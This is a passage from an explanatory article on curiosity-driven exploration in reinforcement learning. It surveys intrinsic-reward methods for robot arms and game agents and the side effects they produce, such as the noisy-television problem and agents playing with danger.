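| Pick and place, six blocks | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Throwing, four blocks | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Flipping, four blocks | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Adding the regularity reward to disagreement raised success at building a three-block tower from 0.40 to 0.75, but lowered success at throwing from 0.49 to 0.32. The difference in flipping is within the spread between runs. With perfect predictions, success on the tower reached 0.99, so nearly all the failures there come from what the world models had not learned. This fits the idea that play leaves gaps in the world models rather than habits. Whether the effects of play are "unwanted" also depends on the task, since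 the chaotic play would have better served a designer who needed a throwing robot.

Even play that favoured chaos produced models good enough for the arm to stack three blocks in two out of five attempts. These success rates can't be compared with those in the 2022 paper, because it used four blocks instead of six, a horizon of 30 steps instead of 20, and a planner that scored plans differently.

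Rewarding regularity alone caused another problem. The arm would make an evenly spaced line of blocks, then touch nothing for the rest of the episode to keep the line intact. By the formula above, a line of six blocks scores about −1.49. Moving a block from one end onto the middle one of the other five would raise the score to about −1.36. But the block doesn't fit the pattern while the arm is moving it, so the score first drops to around −2. At 25 steps a second, a 20-step plan lasts 0.8 seconds, which is probably too short to complete the move, so any change the planner considers would lower the score. Sancaktar and colleagues explain the idleness in similar terms, saying that the arm has no reason to break up a pattern unless a better one lies within the planning horizon.

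The remedy was a small amount of the disagreement bonus, which had caused the original trouble. The bonus gives the arm a reason to disturb a finished line, and it also helped the arm discover lifting sooner. The amount matters, as it did in the worked case. In a variant of the experiment, raising the weight on disagreement from 0.1 to 1 brought back the flipping, and play looked much as it had with disagreement alone.

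The towers in this free play come close to the elaborate stacking that Holdaway and colleagues had found missing in 2021, but the regularity reward measures a feature of the scene, not what the agent has yet to learn. When the researchers placed a small pyramid out of the arm's reach and let the planner use perfect predictions, the arm copied it with its own blocks in 73% of 15 attempts, because repeating an existing pattern makes the scene more regular.

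### An arm with two cubes

Prediction error also makes an arm switch from one kind of play to another. The longest record of this is in *Is Curiosity All You Need?* by Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021). They trained a simulated arm in a bin with sloping walls and two cubes, one red and one blue, and rewarded it only for the error of its world model. Training lasted 100,000 episodes of 20 seconds each, or about 23 days of arm time.

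The arm first pushed both cubes around. It then learned to push a cube up the sloping wall, which made the cube easier to pick up. From about episode 15,000 onward, it mostly handled the red cube. The researchers suspect that lifting reinforced itself, because height was a new dimension in which the world model could be wrong. By about episode 25,000, the arm could reliably lift a cube without the slope.

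After about 40,000 episodes, the agent began deliberately carrying objects out of the workspace and moving cubes over long distances. At around 70,000 it was balancing cubes on their edges and corners, and after about 80,000 it began trying to move both cubes at once. These timings come from a single run, though the researchers say that varied and recognisable behaviours emerged consistently.

Carrying a cube off the workspace can be a fault or a useful skill, depending on what one wants from the arm. On a workbench it would be a side effect, since the cube would no longer be available for any task. Groth and colleagues see it as a skill worth keeping, because the arm has learned to grasp an object, carry it and put it down. They complain that such skills are lost as the world model improves, because the reward shifts to new behaviour and training overwrites the old.

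They tested this view by saving a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. A new policy then had to learn to lift the red cube for a task reward, and it could call on five of the saved copies as fixed helpers. Copies from between 10,000 and 30,000 episodes sped up learning about as much as a hand-designed series of practice rewards. So play without a task can replace some of the designer's work, at least for a skill that happened to come up during play.

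The paper also briefly warns that a policy trained for a later task may keep only a fraction of what it discovered in play and "might also be biased towards exploration" as a side effect. The researchers did not measure this bias, and their own test largely avoided it because the lifting policy started from scratch and the curious copies served only as helpers.

### Curiosity as a help in stacking

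In an earlier experiment, reported in *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay*, Lanier, McAleer and Baldi (2019) used curiosity to train a simulated arm to stack two, three or four blocks at a given spot, a task that chaotic play neglects. In the harder version, the arm received a reward of −1 for every step until all the blocks were in place and no credit for partial success, so an arm that had never finished a tower had nothing to learn from.

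They combined three methods. The first was a curiosity bonus for prediction error. The second was hindsight replay, which reuses a failed attempt by treating whatever the arm achieved as the goal. If a block ended up 10 centimetres to the left of its target, the arm can still learn from the attempt how to put a block there. The researchers applied this to each block separately, so the arm could also learn from attempts in which only some blocks ended up where the altered goal required. The third was a curriculum in which the arm first moved blocks to scattered targets, then finished half-built towers, and then built whole ones.

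Under the all-or-nothing reward, the arm stacked three blocks in 95% of tests with all three methods and in none without curiosity. When the arm received credit for each correctly placed block, curiosity sped up learning but made little difference to the final result (98% with it, 94% without). The arm stacked four blocks only with this partial credit, in 79% of tests. These are the best rates over any 100 consecutive tests, so typical performance was somewhat lower.

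Curiosity was therefore necessary in one case but never enough. Without the curriculum, the arm failed with even two blocks. The bonus helped an arm that could already move blocks come across its first complete tower.

The set-up also kept the bonus from shaping the final policy. Lanier and colleagues trained three policies on the same pool of experience: one for the bonus, one for the task and one for an equal mixture of the two. During training, half of the simulated arms followed the mixed policy and half followed the task policy. Only the task policy controlled the arms in the tests. An arm could therefore drop blocks out of curiosity during training without the final policy being rewarded for it. Mark and colleagues later achieved a similar separation by retraining on the task reward after exploration, but neither method prevents damage during training.

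### Play guided by people's interests, and by touch

The regularity reward requires the designer to specify what a good arrangement looks like. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) took this judgement from GPT-4, a model trained on human-made text and images. They showed it pairs of pictures from earlier exploration, asked which was more interesting, and used the answers to train a reward function that scores any new picture. The agent's world model learned to predict that score. When the agent is in a dull situation, its reward depends mostly on reaching a more interesting one. Once it gets there, the weight on ensemble disagreement increases, so the agent tries new things from there.

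The researchers tested this on a simulated desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. In a million steps of free play, the agent touched most of the objects more often than agents with older bonuses did. The agent that relied on disagreement alone mostly stretched out its arm, and the researchers mention in a footnote that stretching towards a block can push it off the table. The result rests on three runs. A description of the desk written by GPT-4 worked about as well as one written by a person.

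A curious arm's behavior depends on how it perceives the scene as well as on the bonus. Disagreement led to stretching here but to throwing in CEE-US. One likely reason is that the desk agent had only camera images, while CEE-US received the exact position of every block and used world models built around objects.

Interest alone failed much as regularity alone did. In a dungeon game that required fetching a key and opening a chest, the agent without the disagreement bonus often took the key to the chest and then hovered there. Standing at the chest with the key counted as interesting, and opening it would have ended the episode and cut off the reward. This is the same tradeoff as between dropping and stacking, except that the reward comes from human taste instead of novelty. The disagreement bonus got the agent to open the chest, because the agent had not yet learned what opening it would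 do.

Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that play of this kind could be safer than aimless exploration. They counted interactions and task rewards in their experiments but not damage, so this remains a conjecture. An arm that seeks out objects may flail less, but it also has more chances to break them. GPT-4, which guided the play, became unreliable in its judgements when the arm hid part of the desk, and its choices partly reinforced whatever the first round of exploration happened to record.

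A language model can also propose the games, an idea that researchers had already tried with agents in video games by 2023. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, had one suggest practice tasks for a simulated robot that other model-driven agents control by writing programs. A formula then picks the task to try:

$$\text{score} = \text{novelty} \times 4\bar r(1 - \bar r)$$

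Novelty is highest for combinations of object and skill the robot has rarely tried, and $\bar r$ is its estimated success rate with the skills involved. The second factor is 1 when the robot succeeds half the time, 0.36 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 when it always or never succeeds. A throw is no longer attractive just because it always comes out differently, since the robot has to be able to succeed at something.

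After 50 rounds of such play, the robot's success rate on new tasks was 32.3%, compared with 24.7% after randomly chosen play tasks and 23.2% after none. In a different simulator, the skills from play raised the success rate at stacking cubes from 46% (23 of 50 attempts) to 60% (30 of 50). That difference could be chance, but the average over seven tasks also rose, from 40.3% to 49.1%. The success rate fell slightly on one task, and the researchers note that a skill from play can do harm when the robot uses it where it does not fit. They switch off all exploration once the robot has a real task, and they build the skill library mainly from successful attempts.

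A robot's sense of touch can guide play without any model of human taste. Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, point out that disagreement is as high for erratic motions in empty air as for contact with an object, if the models know equally little about both. They split the bonus by sense:

$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = w_{\text{vision}}\,\sigma_{\text{vision}} + w_{\text{touch}}\,\sigma_{\text{touch}} + w_{\text{latent}}\,\sigma_{\text{latent}}$$

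Each $\sigma$ is the disagreement about one kind of signal, and "latent" refers to the robot's compressed internal description of its state. A simulated gripper learned to grasp and lift an object without any task reward when touch was given weight, but rarely engaged with the object when it wasn't.

The weights also had a subtler effect on how many objects the gripper played with. With four objects in the scene, a bonus for touch alone led it to keep handling roughly one of them, and adding vision to the bonus raised that to about two. Touch alone prepared the robot slightly better for a later task of picking up a single object. A designer who knows roughly what the task will be can therefore choose weights to suit it, but free play was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

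Touch draws the arm to objects but does not make it handle them gently. *PlayPolicy* (2026) argues that novelty bonuses in general do not steer a robot towards the safe, object-centred contact that skilled handling needs, and it takes its behaviour from recordings of people playing instead. *PlayWorld* (2026), however, compared images from a robot's unsupervised play with data that people had collected. The human data consisted largely of successful actions, while the robot's play also included missed grasps, collisions and slips. A world model needs examples of such failures to predict them, so a designer who filters out all clumsy play also removes useful training data.

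Undirected curiosity also remains a strong baseline. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of agent with 24 different intrinsic rewards and tested how well the resulting world models helped with later tasks in walking, handling objects and a crafting game. The rewards fell into three families: curiosity (prediction error, model uncertainty or learning progress), visits to rarely seen states, and control over outcomes. The curiosity family did best overall. On simulated movement tasks, many of the rewards produced models that worked as well as models trained on the task itself, but in the crafting game the best reached only 51% of that level.

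## The agent that stops in front of a television

A good enough world model could in principle predict the motion of a thrown block, though this is hard. No model can predict the next picture on a screen of random noise, so an agent that receives a curiosity bonus for prediction error can keep getting the bonus by watching the screen, and it may do this instead of its task. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

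### A television in a maze

The television began as a thought experiment, which *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested in practice. The researchers had not seen the problem in their work on video games, so they set up a test where it should occur, in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. It received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

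With the task reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With an added bonus for prediction error, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested two versions of the bonus, which differed in how the program compressed the camera image before predicting it.

The television drastically slowed learning. The researchers report learning curves but no single figure for the delay. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, so "stops" is too strong a word for them. They also did better than the agents without a bonus, which never reached the goal even with no television to distract them.

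### Why the bonus never fades

A coin flip is the simplest television. Suppose the new channel shows heads (1) or tails (0) with equal probability, and the world model forecasts a number $p$. The expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

A model that gives a fair coin a 0.9 probability of landing heads has an expected squared error of 0.41. Practice moves the forecast to 0.5, which lowers the error by 0.16, to 0.25. More flips can't lower it further, because 0.5 is the best possible forecast for a fair coin. If the coin had two heads, practice would reduce the error to zero.

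Practice removes the term $(p-\frac{1}{2})^2$, which is reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty and comes from the model's lack of experience. The constant $\frac{1}{4}$ is irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from the coin's randomness. A designer wants to reward the agent for finding reducible uncertainty, but prediction error is the sum of both.

A better world model does not solve this. If the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome, an agent with a perfect model still receives an average of 1 bit per coin flip, and 3 bits per change of channel on a television with eight equally likely channels. It would therefore look for the most random thing it could find.

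The bonus needed to hold the agent there depends on the discount factor and the distance to the goal. In the block-stacking case, any constant bonus above 0.05 kept the arm from ever stacking. Each coin flip earns a bonus of $0.25\beta$, so a $\beta$ above 0.2 would have the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a $\beta$ above 0.04 is enough. If the goal is also 50 steps away, and nothing on the way earns a bonus, the threshold falls to about 0.024.

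Events that are not random can trap an agent in the same way. OpenAI points out that prediction error also stays high when the model lacks the information or the capacity to predict well. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a curious warehouse robot could become distracted by another robot whose goal it does not understand. The other robot may be entirely predictable to its own programmers, so whether prediction error is irreducible depends partly on who is predicting.

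*Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (Doyle, Shader and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in a simulated infant that shared a room with two balls and a caregiver. When rewarded for prediction error, the infant often got the caregiver to roll it a ball, then spent most of the game knocking the ball back and forth between its own arms. Its world model still predicted these scenes badly after training on them.

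### Leaving out what the agent cannot affect

One remedy, used by Pathak and colleagues, is to measure prediction error on a compressed description of the image that keeps only what helps to infer the agent's action. The description can omit leaves moving in the wind and a television that changes channels by itself, because neither reveals anything about the action.

The remedy fails when the agent holds the remote control. A new picture is then good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training tends to keep the picture in the description, and the agent again earns a bonus for failing to predict it. One of the two bonuses in the maze experiment worked this way, and the television slowed that agent too.

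Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a natural example in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives through mazes, robs banks and avoids the police. Whenever the car leaves a maze and re-enters it, the banks move to random places. An agent with this bonus and no task reward explored at first, then repeatedly drove in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. It could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode.

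The description may also leave out too much. A person walking up to a robot's table matters to almost any task, even if the robot's next movement doesn't affect them.

In random network distillation, the copying task from the first section, each new image on a television gives the network a new answer to copy. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues added a television to a small grid of rooms, an agent with a bonus based on this task explored poorly. OpenAI had called the method immune to noisy televisions because each image has one fixed correct answer.

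### Asking several models, or subtracting the noise

Ensemble disagreement about the coin becomes small once the models have trained on enough flips. If five models each trained on a separate set of 100 flips, their forecasts would have a variance of about 0.0025, a hundredth of the prediction error.

A real television has far more than two outcomes, so the models may never get enough training on any one picture. In the grid of rooms, the television hardly affected an agent with the disagreement bonus. Mavor-Parker and colleagues then gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the whole game screen with random photographs, and the disagreement agent fell into the trap in both games. In Mario, it did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that disagreement stops being a good estimate of reducible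 uncertainty when the trap contains many new states.

Their own remedy has the world model predict how noisy each outcome will be as well as the outcome itself. The bonus is the prediction error minus the predicted noise:

$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat\mu_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2_{t+1}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the forecast, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the total variance the model predicts and $\eta$ sets how much of it to subtract. For the coin, the model learns to predict a variance of 0.25, so with $\eta = 1$ the bonus averages zero. The method worked with the photographs in both games, but it is sensitive to its settings. In the grid, raising from 0.1 to 1 a number that controls how readily the model predicts noise cut the number of new states visited near a television from 92 to 5. The noise estimates are also least reliable in unfamiliar places, where the agent is supposed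 to explore.

### Paying for progress

Rewarding learning progress seems to solve the problem directly, because the reward stops once the agent's forecast for the coin reaches 0.5, but progress is hard to measure.

The simplest method is to reward the drop in error on a single event after training on it. Suppose the forecast is 0.5, the coin lands heads and training moves the forecast to 0.51. The squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2401, so the agent receives a reward of 0.0099 even though it has learned nothing about the coin. If the next flip is tails, the forecast moves back and the agent receives a similar reward. The model seems to improve after every flip because training always moves its forecast towards the latest outcome.

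In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested this method in a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell always showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, each visit showed 200 new random pixels, each equally likely to be black or white. By the calculation above, the squared error there cannot fall below $200 \times 0.25 = 50$, so the error is at least $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. The table shows the world model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

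| Bonus | Error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the picture | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| Progress on the latest event | 2.94 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

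The agent rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half within a few thousand steps. The agent rewarded for progress on the latest event did much better, but still worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in a measure that relies on a single observation, and the false progress in the coin example may also contribute. Random movement works well here because the grid has no walls, so the agent easily wanders into the learnable half.

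Their solution trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain at each place once the world model has finished learning. The agent is rewarded only for error above that level. If the critic's estimate for a random cell is too low, the agent keeps returning, and each visit gives the critic another example to correct the estimate. The critic learned the noise level of the random cells to within 5% in about 400 steps, long before the world model was accurate. They tested the method only on the grid, which is an easy case because the agent has no body or camera and meets no walls.

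Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested a related method in larger worlds. They trained a second network to predict the error that the previous version of the world model would have made, then subtracted the current version's error. Because the method uses an expected error instead of a single old one, lucky and unlucky outcomes tend to cancel out. In one test, a simulated car in a valley had an extra control that froze the car and returned random readings. The noise reduced the share of states that the progress agent visited from 76.5% to 67.0%. The share fell from 91.2% to 61.0% for ensemble disagreement, and from 90.9% to 12.8% for prediction error on what the agent can affect.

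The progress agent lost the least, but it also explored less than the other two when there was no noise. Its lead over the ensemble under noise is smaller than the spread across its five runs. Doyle and colleagues found a larger drawback to learning progress with their simulated infant, which could start a game with the caregiver by pointing. Under two measures of learning progress, the infant started a game in 42% and 14% of episodes, compared with 87% under ensemble disagreement and 39% for random actions. The infant that started a game in 42% of episodes still learned a world model that predicted new scenes well, so it may have needed less variety than the others.

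### A robot with cubes it cannot reach

Progress is easier to measure when the agent practises goals, because it can count its successes. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) measured progress this way with a simulated arm and two cubes. The arm could achieve four kinds of goal: reaching a point with its gripper, pushing a cube, picking a cube up and placing it, and stacking one cube on the other. *CURIOUS* then added 0, 4 or 7 distracting kinds of goal, which involved pushing other cubes that were out of reach and moved at random. The arm also received the positions of these cubes as extra, useless input.

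In about a tenth of its attempts, the arm tested itself on a randomly chosen kind of goal. Its learning progress $LP_i$ on goals of kind $i$ was its success rate over the most recent tests minus its rate over the same number of tests before those. With $N$ kinds of goal, it then practised kind $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps some practice random, so the arm can detect when a goal that used to be too hard becomes learnable.

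With seven distractors there are eleven kinds of goal, so an arm that chooses at random spends only 4/11 of its practice, or 36%, on goals it can achieve. If instead $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the arm is currently improving only at pushing, it spends 82% of its practice on pushing and 13% on the distractors.

Colas and colleagues ran ten trials for each setting. Distractors slowed learning, but choosing by progress had a larger advantage over choosing at random when there were more distractors. In a run without distractors, the arm learned to reach, then to push, then to pick up and place cubes, and finally to stack them. It moved on as its success rate levelled off, whereas a bonus for novelty might have kept it dropping the first cube it could lift.

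The formula uses the absolute value of progress, so the arm also returns to skills that are getting worse. When the researchers shifted the arm's reading of one cube's position partway through training, it recovered 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 attempts, compared with 78,000 for random choice. But averages over past tests change slowly, so the arm went on practising some goals after mastering them.

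The distant cubes are a milder distraction than a television. The random arm wastes practice on them, but no bonus draws it towards them. Success at an impossible goal also stays near zero, which is a much clearer signal than the fluctuating error on a noisy screen. And the researchers wrote the list of goals themselves, so the arm never had to discover what it could try.

### How far the problem is solved

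The best recent methods lose little performance when tested with the televisions that researchers have built. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compared seven bonuses on twelve simulated tasks, five of which included noise that the agent could trigger. In three of those five, an otherwise useless "drop" action changed the colours of the floor or of an orb. The agents received no task reward, and the researchers counted how often exploration happened to solve the task. With noise, successes fell to almost none for prediction error, random network distillation and three other bonuses, while plain ensemble disagreement and the researchers' refinement of it kept succeeding.

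The refinement applies to a whole planned sequence of steps and subtracts the disagreement that earlier steps already cover, so the agent gains little by probing the same gap twice. In a maze where a four-legged robot could change the colours of the walls, the robot explored less with plain disagreement than it had without the noise. With the refinement, it explored nearly as much as before. In a noisy button puzzle, however, the agent covered the most ground with a different bonus, which had failed on the three "drop" tasks. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

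One likely reason ensembles held up here but failed in Mario is that the new televisions recoloured parts of the scene, while the earlier ones replaced the whole screen. The models in the newer experiments also predicted a compressed description of the image instead of its pixels. If the extent of the noise explains the difference, a method that passes one test may fail another in which noise fills more of the agent's view.

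In 2025, Hou and colleagues still described exploration that withstands noise as an open problem, and I think it remains one outside simulations of this kind. Most of the televisions in these tests show pure noise, which is relatively easy to classify because it has no pattern. Traffic outside a window or a conversation in the next room would be harder, because an agent could go on learning a little about either for years. That would be real learning progress, but it could have nothing to do with the task.

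The usual measures, coverage and success rate, can also miss the distraction. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that an agent with a different kind of bonus covered every cell of a large grid despite a noisy region, but full coverage does not show how long the agent stayed in that region. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that used random network distillation, a novelty bonus, with one whose exploration emerged from training to reach a single goal. A noisy television lowered their success rates by similar amounts, about 11% and 8%, but the agent with the novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the room with the television.

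## Game agents that seek danger or ignore the score

In video games, agents with the copying bonus from random network distillation kept returning to things that could kill them, a different distraction from the noisy television.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced this bonus. If $f$ is the network with fixed random weights and $\hat f$ is the network that learns to copy it, the bonus is the copying error:

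$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The fixed network's output has no meaning, so the method depends on the error being larger for unfamiliar images. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training the copying network on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. They kept the total number of images constant, and the error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the mixture rose. The error therefore roughly indicates how many similar screens the agent has seen.

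The agent also forecast future points and future bonuses separately. The forecast of points stopped at "game over", while the forecast of the bonus continued into the next game. Burda and colleagues give the example of a player who attempts a tricky jump towards a secret room. If the forecast treated death as the end of all discoveries, the player would be too cautious, because dying only means spending time playing back to the same spot. They did not carry the forecast of points into the next game, because the agent could then exploit it by collecting an easy reward near the start, dying on purpose and repeating.

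On Montezuma's Revenge, this agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. An agent that earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen averaged 400 points. It went back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated its previous action at random, so it could not predict which side of the doorway it would end up on.

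The agent with the copying bonus did not have this doorway problem, but once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often turned to playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". The agent behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another game.

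The researchers tentatively suggest that danger stays novel because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Suppose the agent has seen a safe corridor 10,000 times and the view from a jump over the skull 100 times. If the copying error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, as a count bonus is, the jump earns ten times the bonus of the corridor. Dangerous views also accumulate slowly. If each jump has a 20% chance of killing the agent, it averages five jumps per life, but it can stand in the corridor indefinitely. A recording of one game fits this explanation, since many of the peaks in the bonus came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

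Two design choices probably added to the attraction. Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the bonus totals varied, to keep it on a consistent scale. This may have made the reward for jumping shrink more slowly than the copying error. The agent also had little to lose by dying, because it had already collected the points it knew how to get and its forecast of the bonus continued past death.

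Burda and colleagues saw this behavior by watching the agent play, but they did not measure how long it spent with the skulls or test their explanation. Dancing with the skulls also lost the agent few of the points it had learned to collect, whereas each drop in the block-stacking case delayed the task reward. The agent could collect the points first and the bonuses afterwards because collecting points does not end the game, while stacking the block ended the episode.

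The agent may still have lost points it had not yet discovered. To finish the level, it has to save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus gave too little incentive to save keys, and that the agent rarely did. A stronger explorer can create a different problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that an agent's greater competence in the game NetHack exposed a flaw in its reward.

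### New patterns in Tetris and new ways to fall

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested two novelty bonuses, random network distillation and Pathak and colleagues' prediction error, in games where things go wrong even if the player does nothing. One game was a small version of Tetris on a board four squares wide and ten high. The agents, which received only the bonus, made more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse as training went on. Clearing rows brings back a nearly empty board, which is among the most familiar sights in the game.

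In another test, a simulated two-legged robot started out sliding towards a cliff at one metre per second. With a novelty bonus, it learned to jump off the cliff. It also jumped off a pedestal and rolled around on a treadmill. Berseth and colleagues describe the result as maximising the variety and quantity of falls.

These agents had no incentive to raise the score, because it was not part of their reward. But the bonuses also hurt performance when the researchers added them to a task reward. In Tetris and in a level of the game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs, performance was generally much worse with the older exploration bonuses.

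Novelty bonuses help in Montezuma's Revenge because little new happens until the player gets past an obstacle, so seeking novelty leads to skill. They fail in Tetris, where new patterns appear on their own. Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy of agents' experiences to compare how varied they were. In Tetris, novelty seeking added little variety beyond random play. The estimate was 18.6 for the novelty seeker and 17.1 for a random player, a difference within the spread between runs. In Berzerk, an Atari maze game, the figures were 197 and 180.

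Berseth and colleagues reversed the reward. Their method, surprise minimisation, keeps a running estimate $p$ of how likely each state is, given what the agent has seen in the current episode, and rewards likely states:

$$r_{\text{calm}} = \log p(s)$$

In Tetris, the estimate treats every square separately. If a square has been full on 10% of the boards so far, leaving it empty earns $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$ and filling it earns $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$. A tall stack fills many squares that are usually empty, so the agent earns more reward by clearing rows. Without any task reward, it learned to play nearly perfectly, with no deaths, and did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid dying. With the same reward, an agent in Doom learned to dodge fireballs, and the robot learned to brace itself at the edge of the cliff.

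Surprise minimisation fails in the opposite kind of world, where nothing happens by itself, because the agent can collect a high reward by doing nothing. A robot arm with this reward would have no reason to touch blocks lying still on a table, much as the arm rewarded for regularity stopped after making a neat row.

Less obviously, the reward can favour dying. In Doom, the agents ended the game as soon as possible because the next one began with a familiar scene, and the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent piled its pieces into a single tower to lose quickly, so the researchers cleared the board after each loss and let the episode continue. The agent may also have built the tower because the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so each additional step lowers the total and a short game scores higher than a long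 one.

Novelty seeking and surprise minimisation can work together because they cover different spans of time. A novelty bonus usually compares a state with everything the agent has seen in training, while surprise minimisation compares it only with the current episode. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only by going through doors whose positions kept changing. With surprise minimisation alone, it explored too little to find the room, and adding a count-based novelty bonus helped it get there. A novelty bonus also improved the robot's walk on the treadmill.

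Adding surprise minimisation to a task reward for walking sped up learning and reduced falls. Berseth and colleagues suggest that penalising unusual behaviour might also limit the damage from a badly specified reward, but they did not test this. What counts as unusual depends on what the agent can observe, so a robot that cannot detect a chipped block would not avoid chipping one.

### Measuring changes in behaviour

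Someone noticed skull dancing by watching the agent play. Most studies of curiosity report only scores, and they often use games that the agent cannot learn without a bonus, so there is no ordinary behaviour to compare with. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) instead used maps that an agent could mostly learn from the task reward alone.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues compared three intrinsic rewards on maps made of small grids of rooms: a count bonus, a reward based on Pathak and colleagues' prediction error, and a reward for keeping the agent's choice of actions random. The agent had to reach a goal or, on one map, open two doors in the right order. Apart from these intrinsic rewards, it received a reward only for success, and a larger one if it was quick. They adjusted the strength of each intrinsic reward for each map and trained every combination ten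 times.

To compare behaviour, they ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps on each of ten versions of a map and counted how often each agent stood on each square. If $S_x$ is the count for square $x$ and $S'_x$ is the count for the agent trained without a bonus, the divergence is

$$D = \frac{1}{5000}\sum_x |S_x - S'_x|$$

The divergence between two agents is 0 if they spend the same share of their time on each square and 2 if they visit none of the same squares. A divergence of 0.40 means one agent would have to spend a fifth of its steps on different squares to match the other.

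Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured the divergence on four maps, where it ranged from 0.27 to 0.99. A large value did not always mean worse play. On an empty map, the agent with the reward for randomness had a divergence of 0.77 but took a nearly ideal route, while the agent without a bonus sometimes took detours. They do not report how much two agents trained without a bonus would differ, so part of each value may be due to chance.

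The effect on scores varied by map. On a small map with a key and a locked door, the agent without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, and the count bonus made learning faster and more reliable. On a larger version, only agents with a count bonus learned the task. On a map of four connected rooms, all three intrinsic rewards lowered the average score. The agents searched too much within rooms instead of moving on, although they covered about as much of the map as they did without the rewards.

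The divergence of 0.99 came from the map with two doors. The agent rewarded for randomness learned to open the red door, then ignored the blue one it needed next. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suspect it avoided the blue door because opening it could lead to either success or failure.

### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

An agent trained on one combined reward has a single policy that must balance exploring against the task at every step. In *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive*, Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues (2019) trained two policies, one on the exploration bonus alone and one on the task reward alone. They divided each episode into up to eight stretches, and a scheduler randomly picked which policy controlled the agent in each. Both policies learned from all the recorded experience, so the task policy could learn from a reward that the exploring policy had found. None of the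 more elaborate schedulers they tried consistently beat random choice.

A test of the method used a maze with two corridors, one with apples worth 0.05 each and the other with a single reward of 1 at its far end. Agents trained on a combined exploration and task reward often collected the apples and missed the large reward. The agent with separate policies for exploration and the task learned to reach the large reward in all three runs. Here the separation kept the task reward from interfering with exploration, because the exploring policy received nothing for apples.

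Training a separate policy for exploration also keeps the bonus out of the task policy, which is the one the designer will eventually use. The task policy would receive no reward for jumping over skulls. Lanier and colleagues used a similar arrangement for stacking blocks.

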